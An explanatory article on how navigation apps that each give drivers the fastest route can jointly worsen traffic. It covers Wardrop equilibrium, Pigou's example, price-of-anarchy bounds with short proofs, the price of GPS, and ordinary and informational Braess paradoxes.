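# When Individually Helpful AI Assistants Produce Collectively Harmful Outcomes: The Case of Traffic Routing

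## How a navigation app chooses a route, and why the best route for each driver can be bad for all

A navigation app uses map data and live or predicted traffic to recommend a route to one driver. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) reports over 2 billion monthly users of Google Maps worldwide and, as of 2022, 730 million of Gaode Map in China. When that many people follow the same kind of advice, the advice changes the traffic.

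Suppose an accident blocks a freeway. A navigation app correctly tells one driver that taking the next exit and a few side streets will save ten minutes, and it gives several hundred other drivers the same advice. The advice is sensible for each driver, but when they all follow it, the town jams. In Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), Alexandre Bayen, a transportation researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this happens. With only 20 percent of drivers using apps, queues build up at the off-ramps and slow the freeway further, and then the side streets and their intersections jam too. Bayen added that nobody had yet done an analysis that could settle whether the apps do more good than harm when local and wider effects are counted together.

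The same thing could happen wherever many people use similar assistants to seek something limited. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* treats navigation services as one kind of "human-AI ecosystem," in which people act on algorithmic advice. Traffic is a good place to study the problem because travel times are easy to measure and the theory is a century old.

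### From phone signals to a recommended route

A navigation app first estimates how fast traffic is moving on each road. Google Maps does this by combining location reports from the phones of people driving with the app open (Lau, 2020, *Google Maps 101*). The app also needs to predict later traffic, because a driver who leaves now may not reach a bridge on the route for forty minutes.

The second step is to predict traffic. Google uses a machine-learning model to combine live speeds with records of the usual traffic on each road. In Lau's example, vehicles on the 280 freeway in Northern California typically move at 65 miles per hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. According to Google's *Data foundation*, a page for developers, the forecast uses real-time data for nearby segments of the route and relies more on historical data for distant ones.

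The third step is to find the quickest path. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual mathematical model. The road network is a graph, a set of points joined by arcs. Each arc represents a stretch of road, and its weight is the time it takes to cross that stretch in current traffic. A closed road gets a very high weight. The app recommends the path from origin to destination with the smallest total weight. A continent-sized map has hundreds of millions of arcs to search. In the paper's Seattle example, heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge raises the weight of that crossing until I-90, a considerably longer route, becomes faster.

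Finally, the app keeps checking. If a jam forms ahead during the trip, Google Maps reroutes the driver automatically.

In the third step, the search takes the weights as given. It treats traffic on the bridge as fixed, like the bridge's length, and ignores how one more car will affect the people already on it. This simplification is harmless for a single car, which barely changes its driver's own travel time, but less so when the same calculation guides a large share of the cars on the road.

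The app normally minimizes the user's own travel time. By Lau's account, Google Maps also considers whether a road is paved and how large and direct it is, so the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* slightly overstates the case when it says that route calculation rests solely on the driver gaining time. But these other factors are still features of the user's own trip. The calculation leaves out the delay that the user causes other drivers, and the noise, fumes and danger for people who live beside the road. Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh wrote in *The power of collaboration* (July 2026) that all the top navigation products route vehicles individually and that system-wide optimization was "not yet present", although Google had tested a modest form of it.

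### The delay a driver causes

To say how much delay one driver causes, traffic researchers use a travel-time function: a rule giving the time a road takes as a function of how many vehicles use it. The most popular one comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, give it, with its common settings, as

t(x) = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (x/u)⁴)

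where x is the flow of vehicles, u is the road's capacity and t₀ is the time the road takes when empty. The fourth power keeps the delay tiny at first and then makes it grow fast. At half of capacity the trip takes about 1 percent longer than on an empty road, at capacity 15 percent longer, and at twice capacity 3.4 times as long. The function is crude. It assumes a steady flow and ignores how queues grow and shrink over an afternoon, which is why researchers also build models that follow traffic through time.

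An extra driver on a busy road with x vehicles spends time t(x) travelling along it. That driver also slows everyone else slightly, and these delays add up to x × t′(x), where t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with each added vehicle. The combined delay to others is an externality, a harm that one person's choice imposes on people who had no say in it.

Suppose a freeway trip takes 20 minutes when the road is empty and 23 minutes now that it is exactly at capacity, while an empty back road takes 25. A driver who picks the freeway saves 2 minutes but, by the formula above, adds a total of 12 minutes of delay, spread over so many other cars that nobody notices. An app that compares 23 with 25 will correctly recommend the freeway as the faster route for its user.

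In a *user equilibrium*, no driver can save time by switching route alone. All the routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. Researchers also call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after the British traffic researcher John Wardrop, who described it in 1952. The *system optimum* is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time over all drivers. The two patterns differ only because drivers in a user equilibrium ignore the delay they cause others. Boyles and colleagues show that the two have nearly the same mathematics. If each road's travel time t(x), where x is the traffic on that road, is replaced with t(x) + x × t′(x), so that each driver counts the delay to others in full, the user equilibrium of the altered network is the system optimum of the real one.

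### Pigou's two roads

The standard illustration of how individual route choices can be collectively harmful comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 imagined carts travelling between two points by either of two roads. He argued that if drivers chose freely, the carts would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome, but that moving a few carts off the worse road could greatly help those who remained while adding little trouble on the other. McDonald (2013) explains in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* that Pigou meant the example to support a general claim about industries with diminishing returns. The economist Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the claim was wrong, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions of his book. Transportation economists revived it in the 1950s to illustrate road congestion.

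Pigou gave no numbers, but later writers use a version in which the first road always takes 1 hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers and a full hour with all of them.

The second road is faster whenever its share of drivers is below 1, so everyone still on the first road has a reason to switch. The only user equilibrium has all drivers on the second road, each taking 1 hour. The system optimum minimizes the average time. If a share x of drivers take the second road, they spend x hours each and the remaining 1 − x spend 1 hour each, so the average is 1 − x + x² hours. This is smallest at x = 1/2, where the average is 3/4 of an hour.

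| Share of drivers on the second road | Time on the second road | Time a driver saves by switching to it | Total delay the switch causes others | Average time, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 min | 60 min | 0 min | 60 min |
| 25% | 15 min | 45 min | 15 min | 48.75 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 45 min |
| 75% | 45 min | 15 min | 45 min | 48.75 min |
| 100% | 60 min | 0 min | 60 min | 60 min |

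Until half the drivers are on the second road, each driver who switches to it saves more time than the switch adds to other drivers' trips. After that, a driver who switches still saves time but adds more than that to the other trips combined. For example, if 750 of 1,000 drivers are already on the second road, one more driver saves 15 minutes by switching but adds 3.6 seconds to each of the 750 trips, a total of 45 minutes.

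The *price of anarchy* measures the loss as total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. In this example, it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Other networks and travel-time functions give other values, some much larger.

Nobody in this example is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium. Half of the drivers still take an hour, and the other half take thirty minutes. But the optimum does not hold by itself, because each driver on the slow road can save half an hour by switching to the other road. It also raises the question of how to decide fairly who has to take the slow road.

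### Why better information pushes traffic toward the equilibrium

The theory of user equilibrium assumes that drivers care only about travel time and know the state of every road. Real drivers don't fully meet these assumptions. Boyles and colleagues note that when a closed road reopens, some drivers stay on the detour they had learned, perhaps because switching back would save too little time to bother. A navigation app removes much of this ignorance and habit by finding the faster route and sending its users there. That route slows down as they arrive, and the process continues until no one can save time by switching routes.

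Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, simulated this for the I-210 freeway through Pasadena, California, and two parallel city roads. With no app users, most traffic stayed on the freeway, which was slow while the city roads were fast. As the share of app users grew, more cars left the freeway, and at around 17 percent the travel times had evened out. That figure applies to one corridor at one level of demand, but it suggests that an app can bring traffic close to equilibrium long before everybody uses it, because there only need to be enough app users to close the gap in travel times that the other drivers leave.

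Toso and colleagues reached a related result with a mathematical model of two routes, in which some drivers have fixed habits and others respond to live travel times. When the informed drivers nearly always take the faster route, traffic settles close to a Wardrop equilibrium.

Whether that is an improvement depends on where the traffic started. On Pigou's roads, suppose that drivers without an app keep to the one-hour road out of habit, while app users take the other. The first column of the table is then the adoption rate, the share of drivers who follow the app's recommendations. As adoption rises from zero to half, the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45. As it rises from half to all drivers, the average returns to 60. Yet at 75 percent adoption, app users still arrive 15 minutes sooner than the rest, so they have no reason to stop using the app, and a survey of their satisfaction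 would not reveal the problem.

This is why navigation apps reduce congestion in some cases but not in others. Some use of them can relieve a crowded freeway that drivers would otherwise stay on. But nothing in the calculation makes the apps stop diverting drivers at the point where total travel time is lowest.

### Three kinds of harm

The price of anarchy measures the harm of longer journeys, which is also the focus of most of the theory. Toso and colleagues add a form of this harm that average travel times on the two routes would not show. In their model, the roads have limited room, and informed drivers can head for one route faster than it can admit them. The excess drivers then wait in a growing queue at the entrance, even though the two roads together have enough capacity for everyone.

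Total travel time counts only people in vehicles, so it leaves out the effects on people who live along the roads. A traffic pattern could be the system optimum and still send a steady line of cars past a school. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, analyzed 90 news articles about incidents that navigation technologies had caused and found both congestion and safety problems in local communities. Press coverage is good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often, because streets without incidents do not make the news. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) simulated different adoption rates in three cities and found that at high adoption the services sent vehicles down fewer distinct roads, which concentrated congestion and emissions there. The burden on some streets can therefore grow whether or not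 the average trip gets faster.

The third harm is instability, which arises when many drivers react to the same traffic news at once. Highway A slows down, the apps send their users to highway B, B fills up, and the apps send the next wave back to A. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, showed that general use of routing apps can produce such swings in a model of real-time routing. The price of anarchy doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the optimum with an equilibrium, and here traffic never reaches equilibrium. Toso and colleagues, however, proved that traffic in their two-route model always settles down. The speed of drivers' reactions seems to matter a lot, and Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose regulating it.

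AI agents that choose their own routes can swing between roads in the same way. In an experiment from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), researchers replaced a traffic message containing a warning with plain numerical reports. In the next round, 96 to 100 percent of the AI agents moved onto the road that had been almost empty, and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and the average trip in later rounds took 67 to 74 minutes.

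## How large the loss can be in theory: price-of-anarchy bounds

On Pigou's two roads, drivers who each pick the faster road spend 4/3 as long travelling as they would at the system optimum. Computer scientists have worked out how large the loss can get in a city with thousands of roads and crossing trips. The maximum depends on how sharply roads slow down as they fill, and hardly at all on the street map.

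The measure comes from research on the internet, where no central authority decides which way data travels. To measure how much performance a network loses without one, *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the cost of the optimum. Computer scientists already had similar ratios for the harm done by missing information and by limited computing power, and this one measured the harm done by missing coordination. The paper called it the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou later renamed it the price of anarchy.

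In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's first model, two users each send one unit of data over one of two identical links, and the cost is the load on the busier link. If both choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. They pick the same link half the time, so the busier link carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 unit if they take different links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that this ratio of 3/2 is the worst possible for two identical links, however many users there are.

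### The 4/3 theorem and its proof

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) applied the measure to road traffic, with total travel time as the cost. They proved that if every road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3. This bound holds for networks of any size and layout, with any number of origins and destinations, and Pigou's two-road example reaches it.

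Their proof takes several pages, but Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) found one that takes a few lines, in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*. In the shorter proof, each road's travel time is ax + b, where x is the traffic on the road, a is the time that each unit of traffic adds, and b is the travel time when the road is empty. Neither a nor b is negative. The traffic on a road is f at the user equilibrium and f* at the system optimum.

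First, imagine freezing every road's travel time at its equilibrium value, af + b, so that it no longer changes with traffic. At these frozen times every driver is already on a fastest route, because that is what equilibrium means. Moving the drivers to the routes they would use at the optimum therefore cannot lower the total. Summed over all roads,

total of (af + b)f ≤ total of (af + b)f*

The left side is the total travel time at equilibrium. The right side is not quite the total at the optimum, because it still uses the frozen times. The second step is to separate out the error on each road:

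(af + b)f* = (af* + b)f* + a(f − f*)f*

The third step shows that the error is small. The square (f* − f/2)² cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives (f − f*)f* ≤ f²/4. So

a(f − f*)f* ≤ af²/4

and af²/4 is at most a quarter of (af + b)f, the time that drivers spend on that road at equilibrium.

Summing over all the roads shows that the equilibrium total is at most the optimum total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimum total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimum total.

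The proof uses the layout of the network only in its first step, which works for every layout, and then takes one road at a time. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that the worst possible ratio is also independent of layout for a much wider range of travel-time functions than straight lines. Under mild conditions on these functions, a set of parallel roads between two points can come arbitrarily close to that ratio, and two roads are enough if one of them can have a constant travel time. Roughgarden's explanation is that drivers overcrowd a road that would be useful if fewer of them took it. Other losses that a big network might add, for instance when trips with different destinations get in each other's way, do not raise the worst case.

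### Why steep travel-time functions are dangerous

Only the third step of the proof uses straight lines. For other functions, the quarter becomes a larger fraction, β, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β). Many traffic models use polynomials, which are sums of powers of x. If the highest power is d and no coefficient is negative, the bound is

price of anarchy ≤ 1 / (1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d))

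This gives 4/3 for d = 1 and about 2.15 for d = 4, the degree of the Bureau of Public Roads function.

A small change to Pigou's example reaches these values exactly. The first road still takes an hour, but the second now takes x^d hours when a share x of the drivers use it. All drivers still end up on the second road at equilibrium and take an hour each. The optimum gets better and better as d rises:

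| Degree d | Share on the second road at the optimum | Time on the second road | Average time, all drivers | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 min | 45 min | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 20 min | 36.9 min | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 15 min | 31.7 min | 1.90 |
| 4 | 67% | 12 min | 27.9 min | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 5.5 min | 17.1 min | 3.51 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.2 min | 5.6 min | 10.7 |

When the degree d is high, the second road stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. Keeping a few drivers off it would make the trip much faster for everyone else on it, but no driver has a reason to stay off. When the road is full, one more driver spends an hour on it and adds a total of d hours to other people's trips, or four hours at degree 4. As d grows, the price of anarchy rises without limit.

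Delay functions that rise steeply near a road's capacity also allow large losses, for the same reason. Roughgarden calculated the bound for a standard model of queues, in which delay becomes infinite as the flow approaches capacity. The price of anarchy can be as high as 2.1 if total traffic can reach 90 percent of the smallest link's capacity, and 5.5 if it can reach 99 percent.

These examples are extreme in that the second road takes no time at all when empty. On real roads, even a driver alone at night needs a good part of the rush-hour travel time. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2008) took this into account in *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games*. If congestion at most doubles the time on any road, the bound for degree 4 falls from 2.15 to 1.365. With the usual settings of the Bureau of Public Roads function, a road's travel time doubles at about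 1.6 times its capacity, so the condition allows for quite heavy traffic. Correa and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which rush-hour trips in Los Angeles, then the most congested city in the United States, took on average 1.75 times as long as trips on empty roads, though some roads will have been well above that.

### Twice the traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a bound that holds however steeply travel times rise with traffic. If travel times vary continuously with traffic and never fall as it increases, total travel time at equilibrium is at most the lowest possible total for twice as much traffic between each origin and destination.

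Frozen times also explain this result. Let g be the traffic on a road in some pattern that carries twice as many drivers. At the frozen equilibrium times, none of these drivers can have a faster trip than the equilibrium drivers with the same origin and destination. Since there are twice as many of them, their frozen total is at least twice the equilibrium total. On a road where g is at least f, the frozen time is no longer than the real one, so the frozen total is at most the real total for the doubled traffic. On a road where g is smaller than f, the frozen total is less than the equilibrium drivers' total there. In both cases, the frozen total is at most the sum of the two real totals. Over the whole network, then, twice the equilibrium total is at most the doubled-traffic total plus the equilibrium total. Subtracting the equilibrium total from both sides shows that it is at most the doubled-traffic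 total.

Correa and colleagues showed that 25 percent more traffic is enough for straight-line functions, instead of 100 percent. Their formula gives about 53 percent for polynomials of degree 4.

The theorem guarantees only that today's traffic is no worse than the best possible routing of twice as many cars, which could still be severely congested.

### When drivers are few

These results all assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) describes what can happen when each driver noticeably affects travel times. In one example, roads connect three towns, U, V and W. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each take as many minutes as they have drivers. The roads from V and W back to U take no time. There are four drivers, who want to travel from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V respectively.

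If all four drive directly, each takes 1 minute, for a total of 4. If each goes through the third town instead, the two who start at U take 3 minutes each and the other two take 2 minutes each, for a total of 10. This is also an equilibrium. If the driver from U to V switched to the direct road, for example, there would be three drivers on it and the trip would still take 3 minutes. The ratio of the two totals is 10/4, or 5/2.

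In a large population, one driver who switches to a quieter road leaves it quiet. With only four drivers, a single switch congests the road, which can keep all four in the bad arrangement.

For drivers of equal size and straight-line functions, 5/2 is also the worst possible value. The proof resembles the one for 4/3. Let f be the number of drivers on a road at equilibrium and f* the number at the optimum. A driver who switches alone to their optimum route would find at most f + 1 drivers on each of its roads, and at equilibrium this switch cannot shorten the trip. The proof then uses an inequality for whole numbers, f*(f + 1) ≤ (5/3)f*² + (1/3)f², in place of the square in the earlier proof. Summing over all roads shows that the equilibrium total is at most 5/3 of the optimum total plus 1/3 of itself, and hence at most 5/2 of the optimum total.

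A city's commuters are much closer to the large population than to the four drivers. The four-driver case would matter if a few operators each sent a large convoy down a single route. Roughgarden and Tardos found that the double-traffic result still holds when operators can divide their traffic among several routes, but fails when each must keep to one.

### Very light and very heavy traffic

The price of anarchy also changes with the amount of traffic. In Pigou's example, a traffic level of 1 means just enough drivers to make the second road take an hour if they all use it. At levels up to 0.5, the equilibrium and the optimum both put everyone on the second road, so the ratio is 1. The ratio then rises, reaching 4/3 at a level of 1. Beyond that, each additional driver takes an hour in both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the ratio falls to 1.14 at a level of 2 and 1.03 at 10.

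This pattern is easy to explain in light traffic if every road takes some time to travel even when empty. Correa and colleagues note that if congestion makes no road more than k times slower than when empty, the price of anarchy is at most k, whatever functions relate travel time to traffic. As traffic thins out, k approaches 1, and so does the price of anarchy.

If every road follows the Bureau of Public Roads function, the equilibrium approaches the optimum in extremely heavy traffic. The time a road takes when empty becomes negligible, and only the fourth-power term matters. On every road, the delay a driver causes others is then four times the driver's own travel time, so the route that is fastest for the driver also adds least to the total travel time.

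Wu, Möhring and Xu (2018), in *Selfishness need not be bad*, proved that the ratio approaches 1 as demand grows for all polynomial functions, even when the degree differs between roads. Colini-Baldeschi and others had earlier proved this only for cases where no origin-destination pair's share of the traffic shrinks to nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that when demand stays high, no policy for guiding drivers can reduce the average travel time by much.

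That conclusion depends heavily on the travel-time functions. At five times a road's capacity, the Bureau of Public Roads function gives a travel time about 95 times that of the empty road, but no road can carry five times its capacity, so the limit describes the formula better than it describes real congestion. The ratio can also be near 1 when the loss has not shrunk. On Pigou's roads, drivers waste the same number of driver-hours at a demand of 10 as at a demand of 1, and the ratio falls only because total travel time grows.

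Correa and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy is probably largest at intermediate levels of congestion. In light traffic, the best route for each driver is also best for everyone. In very heavy traffic, the main problem is a shortage of road rather than drivers' choice of routes.

### What the theorems assume

The standard model fixes the number of trips between each origin and destination. If an app makes a congested crossing easier, some people who would otherwise have stayed home or taken the train may drive. Total travel time could then rise even though the routes had improved. The price of anarchy doesn't measure this increase, because it compares two ways of routing the same trips.

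The model also assumes that drivers know every travel time exactly. Small errors raise the bound only moderately. If drivers accept any route that takes up to 10 percent longer than the fastest, the first step of the proof holds with an extra factor of 1.1, and the remaining steps give a bound of about 1.52 instead of 1.33. Badly informed drivers can do much worse, because the bound covers only traffic at or near equilibrium. Navigation apps push traffic toward equilibrium, so the theorems probably fit a city better once many of its drivers use them.

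The assumption that travel time is the only cost is a more serious restriction. The proof also works for fuel or money, provided that drivers choose their routes to minimize the same cost that the total measures. But drivers do not choose routes to minimize noise outside other people's homes. If the total includes such harm, the first step of the proof fails and the 4/3 bound no longer applies.

The standard model sets no hard limit on how many cars a road can take. Correa and colleagues added such limits in their 2004 paper and found that some equilibria become arbitrarily bad. In their example, two narrow roads each have room for half the drivers. At the optimum, half the drivers use each narrow road, and everybody takes 1.5 hours. But a connecting road lets drivers use both narrow roads on one trip, which takes only an hour. If half the drivers do that, they fill both roads, and the other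 half must take a detour of M hours. Nobody can save time by switching routes alone, because the narrow roads are full. The average travel time is then (M + 1)/3 times the optimum, a ratio that grows without limit as the detour gets longer. The *best* equilibrium in such a network is still within 4/3 of the optimum when each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, but nothing in the model ensures that traffic will reach that equilibrium.

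### Re-planning at every junction: the price of GPS

The theorems also treat traffic as a steady flow, as if each car were on every road of its route at once. A real car is in one place at a time and delays only the cars that arrive after it. Ismaili (2017), in *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy*, studied a model with both of these features. Time moves in steps, and cars queue at the entrance to each road. A fixed number can enter at each step, and each car then takes a fixed time to drive through.

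With this change, an equilibrium may not exist. A driver who knows everyone else's plans may still need an impractical amount of computation to find the fastest route, or even one reasonably close to it. Ismaili therefore argues that it makes little sense to assume that drivers plan perfectly, and instead models them as users of a simple navigation app. At each junction, a driver looks up the current queues, recalculates the shortest route and follows it to the next junction. The *price of GPS* is the worst total travel time that can result, divided by the best total under full coordination.

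Ismaili first shows that these drivers may never arrive. The example has two ring roads, one inside the other, with crossings at each corner. Each driver starts on one ring and can reach their destination only from the other. At each corner, a driver sees a queue at the crossing and calculates that crossing at the next corner would take no longer, so the driver carries on. By the next corner the other cars have moved along too, and the driver faces the same choice. All of them can circle forever, although each could have arrived almost at once by crossing.

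Forbidding drivers to visit a junction twice prevents endless circling, but they can still go most of the way around the ring. As the ring and the number of cars grow, the best trips stay short while the drivers' actual trips get longer. The price of GPS therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of junctions and drivers, so no fixed bound like 4/3 holds when drivers keep re-planning from a snapshot of current traffic.

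The double ring is an artificial example that depends on drivers always putting off crossing when they see no advantage in doing it now. Commercial apps forecast traffic rather than relying only on current queues, and a forecast that took the other cars' movements into account might break the loop. Ismaili's theorem shows that the worst case is unlimited, but it does not show how often similar cases occur. Ismaili suggests studying average and less extreme cases next.

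### What a bound can tell a city

For a city, the most practical use of a price-of-anarchy bound may be to calculate the most that coordination could save. If the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, even a perfect system that assigned every driver a route could cut total travel time by at most 25 percent. The limit is 53.5 percent when travel times are polynomials of degree 4, and 27 percent if congestion also no more than doubles the time on any road. A company that promises larger savings from better routing alone, for the same trips on the same roads, is either wrong or relying on something outside the model, such as queues that better timing would prevent.

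The bound does not show how much a city is actually losing. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) call such results overly pessimistic by nature. They estimate a price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22 from students' journeys to school in Singapore.

The bound compares an equilibrium with the optimum. Traffic before navigation apps may have been at neither, so the bound also does not show whether the apps have made traffic better or worse.

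A small ratio can also mean a large total loss. If a city's drivers spend a million hours a day on the road and the ratio is 1.05, better routes could save about 48,000 hours a day.

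## How extra routes and extra information can slow everyone: Braess effects

On Pigou's two roads, too many drivers use one useful road, but closing it would not make their trips faster. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which closing a road would make every trip faster. Adding that road slows everyone down, even though the number of trips and all the other roads stay the same. An added road or option that makes the equilibrium slower for everyone has a *Braess effect*, better known as Braess's paradox.

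### Four thousand drivers and a free shortcut

In a common version of the example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are short and narrow. Each takes (drivers/100) minutes, so the trip along it takes 20 minutes when 2,000 drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are long and wide and always take 45 minutes.

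The two routes are symmetric, so at the user equilibrium half the drivers take each one, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now suppose the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it takes 20 minutes to reach A, crosses to B, and takes another 20 minutes to reach End. The trip takes 40 minutes instead of 65, so other drivers switch to it. The table shows what happens as more drivers switch, with the rest split evenly between the old routes.

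| Drivers using the link | Time via the link | Time on either old route | Average time, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 min | 65 min | 65 min |
| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,000 | 60 min | 75 min | 67.5 min |
| 3,000 | 70 min | 80 min | 72.5 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | 85 min | 80 min |

The route over the link is the fastest in every row, so drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use it and each trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who switches back alone to the old route through A needs 85 minutes, 40 on the congested narrow road and 45 on the wide one. The drivers could all return to 65 minutes by agreeing to ignore the link, but then any one of them could save 25 minutes by breaking the agreement.

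At the system optimum, 500 drivers use the link, and the average trip is only about 20 seconds shorter than it would be without the link. Those 500 drivers take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5 minutes and would be better off if the link did not exist.

The effect also depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the link cuts everyone's trip from 55 minutes to 40. It starts to do harm above 3,000 drivers and is at its worst with 4,500, when trips take 90 minutes instead of 67.5. That ratio, 4/3, is the largest possible when each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic. Above 4,500, some drivers go back to the old routes, and at 9,000 nobody uses the link.

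Braess's paradox can also occur when the added link takes time to cross. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, give Braess's original example, in which six cars share the network and the link takes 10 units of time plus 1 for each car on it. Opening the link raises every driver's travel time from 83 to 92.

### An app can open a shortcut without building one

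Drivers can't use a road they don't know about. Suppose the link from A to B had always existed as a lane through a housing estate, known only to residents. If a navigation app shows it to all 4,000 drivers, their trips go from 65 minutes to 80, just as if the city had built it.

When only some drivers have the app and the rest do not know about the lane, the first column of the table shows the number of app users. The average trip is shortest when 12.5 percent of drivers use the app. Above 25 percent, it is longer than before the app existed. App users still have shorter trips than before the app until adoption reaches 62.5 percent, and beyond that their trips are longer too. But they always arrive before the drivers without the app, as on Pigou's roads.

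In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) developed a general theory of how extra information can slow drivers. In their model, each group of drivers knows a certain set of roads and takes the fastest route using only those roads. An *informational Braess paradox* occurs if one group learns of additional roads, no other group's knowledge changes, and the first group's trip takes longer at the new equilibrium.

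One of their examples has a layout in which an ordinary Braess effect is impossible. Two roads, P and Q, lead from Start to a village, and two more, R and S, lead from the village to End. A highway runs directly from Start to End. At first, 3,250 drivers know Q, R and the highway, and another 1,000 know P, S and the highway. Then the larger group learns about P. With the paper's numbers scaled to minutes and drivers, this happens:

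| Road | Minutes with x drivers | Drivers before | Drivers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Start to village | x/200 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Q, Start to village | 7.5 + x/100 | 750 | 0 |
| R, village to End | x/75 | 750 | 1,500 |
| S, village to End | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Highway | x/100 | 2,500 | 2,750 |

Every trip takes 25 minutes before the change and 27.5 minutes afterwards. P is a better way to the village than Q, so the larger group switches to it, including some drivers who had been using the highway. The extra traffic slows down the smaller group, who need P to reach S, so they take the highway instead. S, the only road that never slows down with traffic, ends up empty, while all 4,250 drivers use roads that do.

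### Where extra information cannot backfire

For traffic with one origin and one destination, Acemoglu and colleagues worked out exactly which road layouts are safe from the paradox. In the simplest safe layouts, called *linearly independent* networks, every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Joining several of these networks end to end also gives a safe layout. In any other layout, some choice of travel-time functions and groups of drivers produces the paradox.

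Pigou's two roads are safe because each route is a single, separate road. Drivers who learn about the second road can slow each other down, but their trips never take longer than the hour they took before. The village example is not safe, because the route along P and R shares P with one route and R with another. Without the highway it would be safe, because it would be two pairs of parallel roads joined at the village.

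The proof for a linearly independent network is by contradiction. Suppose a group learns of new roads and its trip gets slower. It still knows its old routes, so every route it used before must have slowed, or it would have switched back to one that hadn't. The same is true of any other group whose trip got slower. A group whose trip did not get slower cannot now be using a slowed route, because it already knew that route and would have taken it before, when it was faster than the group's trip. The slowed routes together therefore carry no more traffic than before, and the other routes carry no less. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if every route has a road that no other route uses, such a shift in traffic cannot slow all of the former routes and none of the latter.

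More layouts are safe if only one group of drivers still has roads to learn and everyone else already knows them all. The paradox is then impossible as long as no two routes use the same road in opposite directions, and the same condition rules out the ordinary Braess effect. Braess's own network doesn't meet this condition, because drivers could use a two-way link between A and B in either direction. If 2,000 of the 4,000 drivers already use the link, the others take 75 minutes. When the others learn about it too, they take 80 minutes.

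Few real road networks belong to the safe class, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. The theorem shows that almost any city map could produce the paradox with suitable travel times and gaps in drivers' knowledge, but it doesn't show how often real cities meet those conditions.

### Models of live traffic information

In that theory, drivers either know about a road or do not. Navigation apps also tell them how busy each road is. Bittihn and Schadschneider, physicists at the University of Cologne, simulated drivers with this more realistic information on Braess's network to see whether they would end up in the bad equilibrium.

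In the simulation, roads are rows of cells, and a car can move forward only if the cell ahead is empty, so queues can form and block junctions. To provide app-like information, the program counts the cars on each road and estimates the travel time from their density. Drivers follow the estimates 90 percent of the time and otherwise choose at random. In separate runs, drivers have no app and rely on their own last 30 trips.

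Bittihn and Schadschneider tried four combinations of traffic and length of the new route. They knew the equilibrium for each from earlier work in which they had set the drivers' choices by hand.

| Cars | Length of new route compared with old ones | Equilibrium trip without and with the new road (simulation steps) | Effect of the new road with app-like information | Effect with drivers' own memory |
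|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 50% | 692, 615 | faster | faster |
| 154 | 90% | 691, 670 | slower | faster |
| 248 | 40% | 764, 978 | slower | slower |
| 712 | 70% | 1,991, 2,177 | slower on two of three routes | slower |

In the first case, the app-like information correctly guides nearly everyone onto a better road. In the third, it leads drivers into the Braess effect. But commuters who rely on memory also find the shortcut if they try the routes for long enough, so the harm occurs even without the app.

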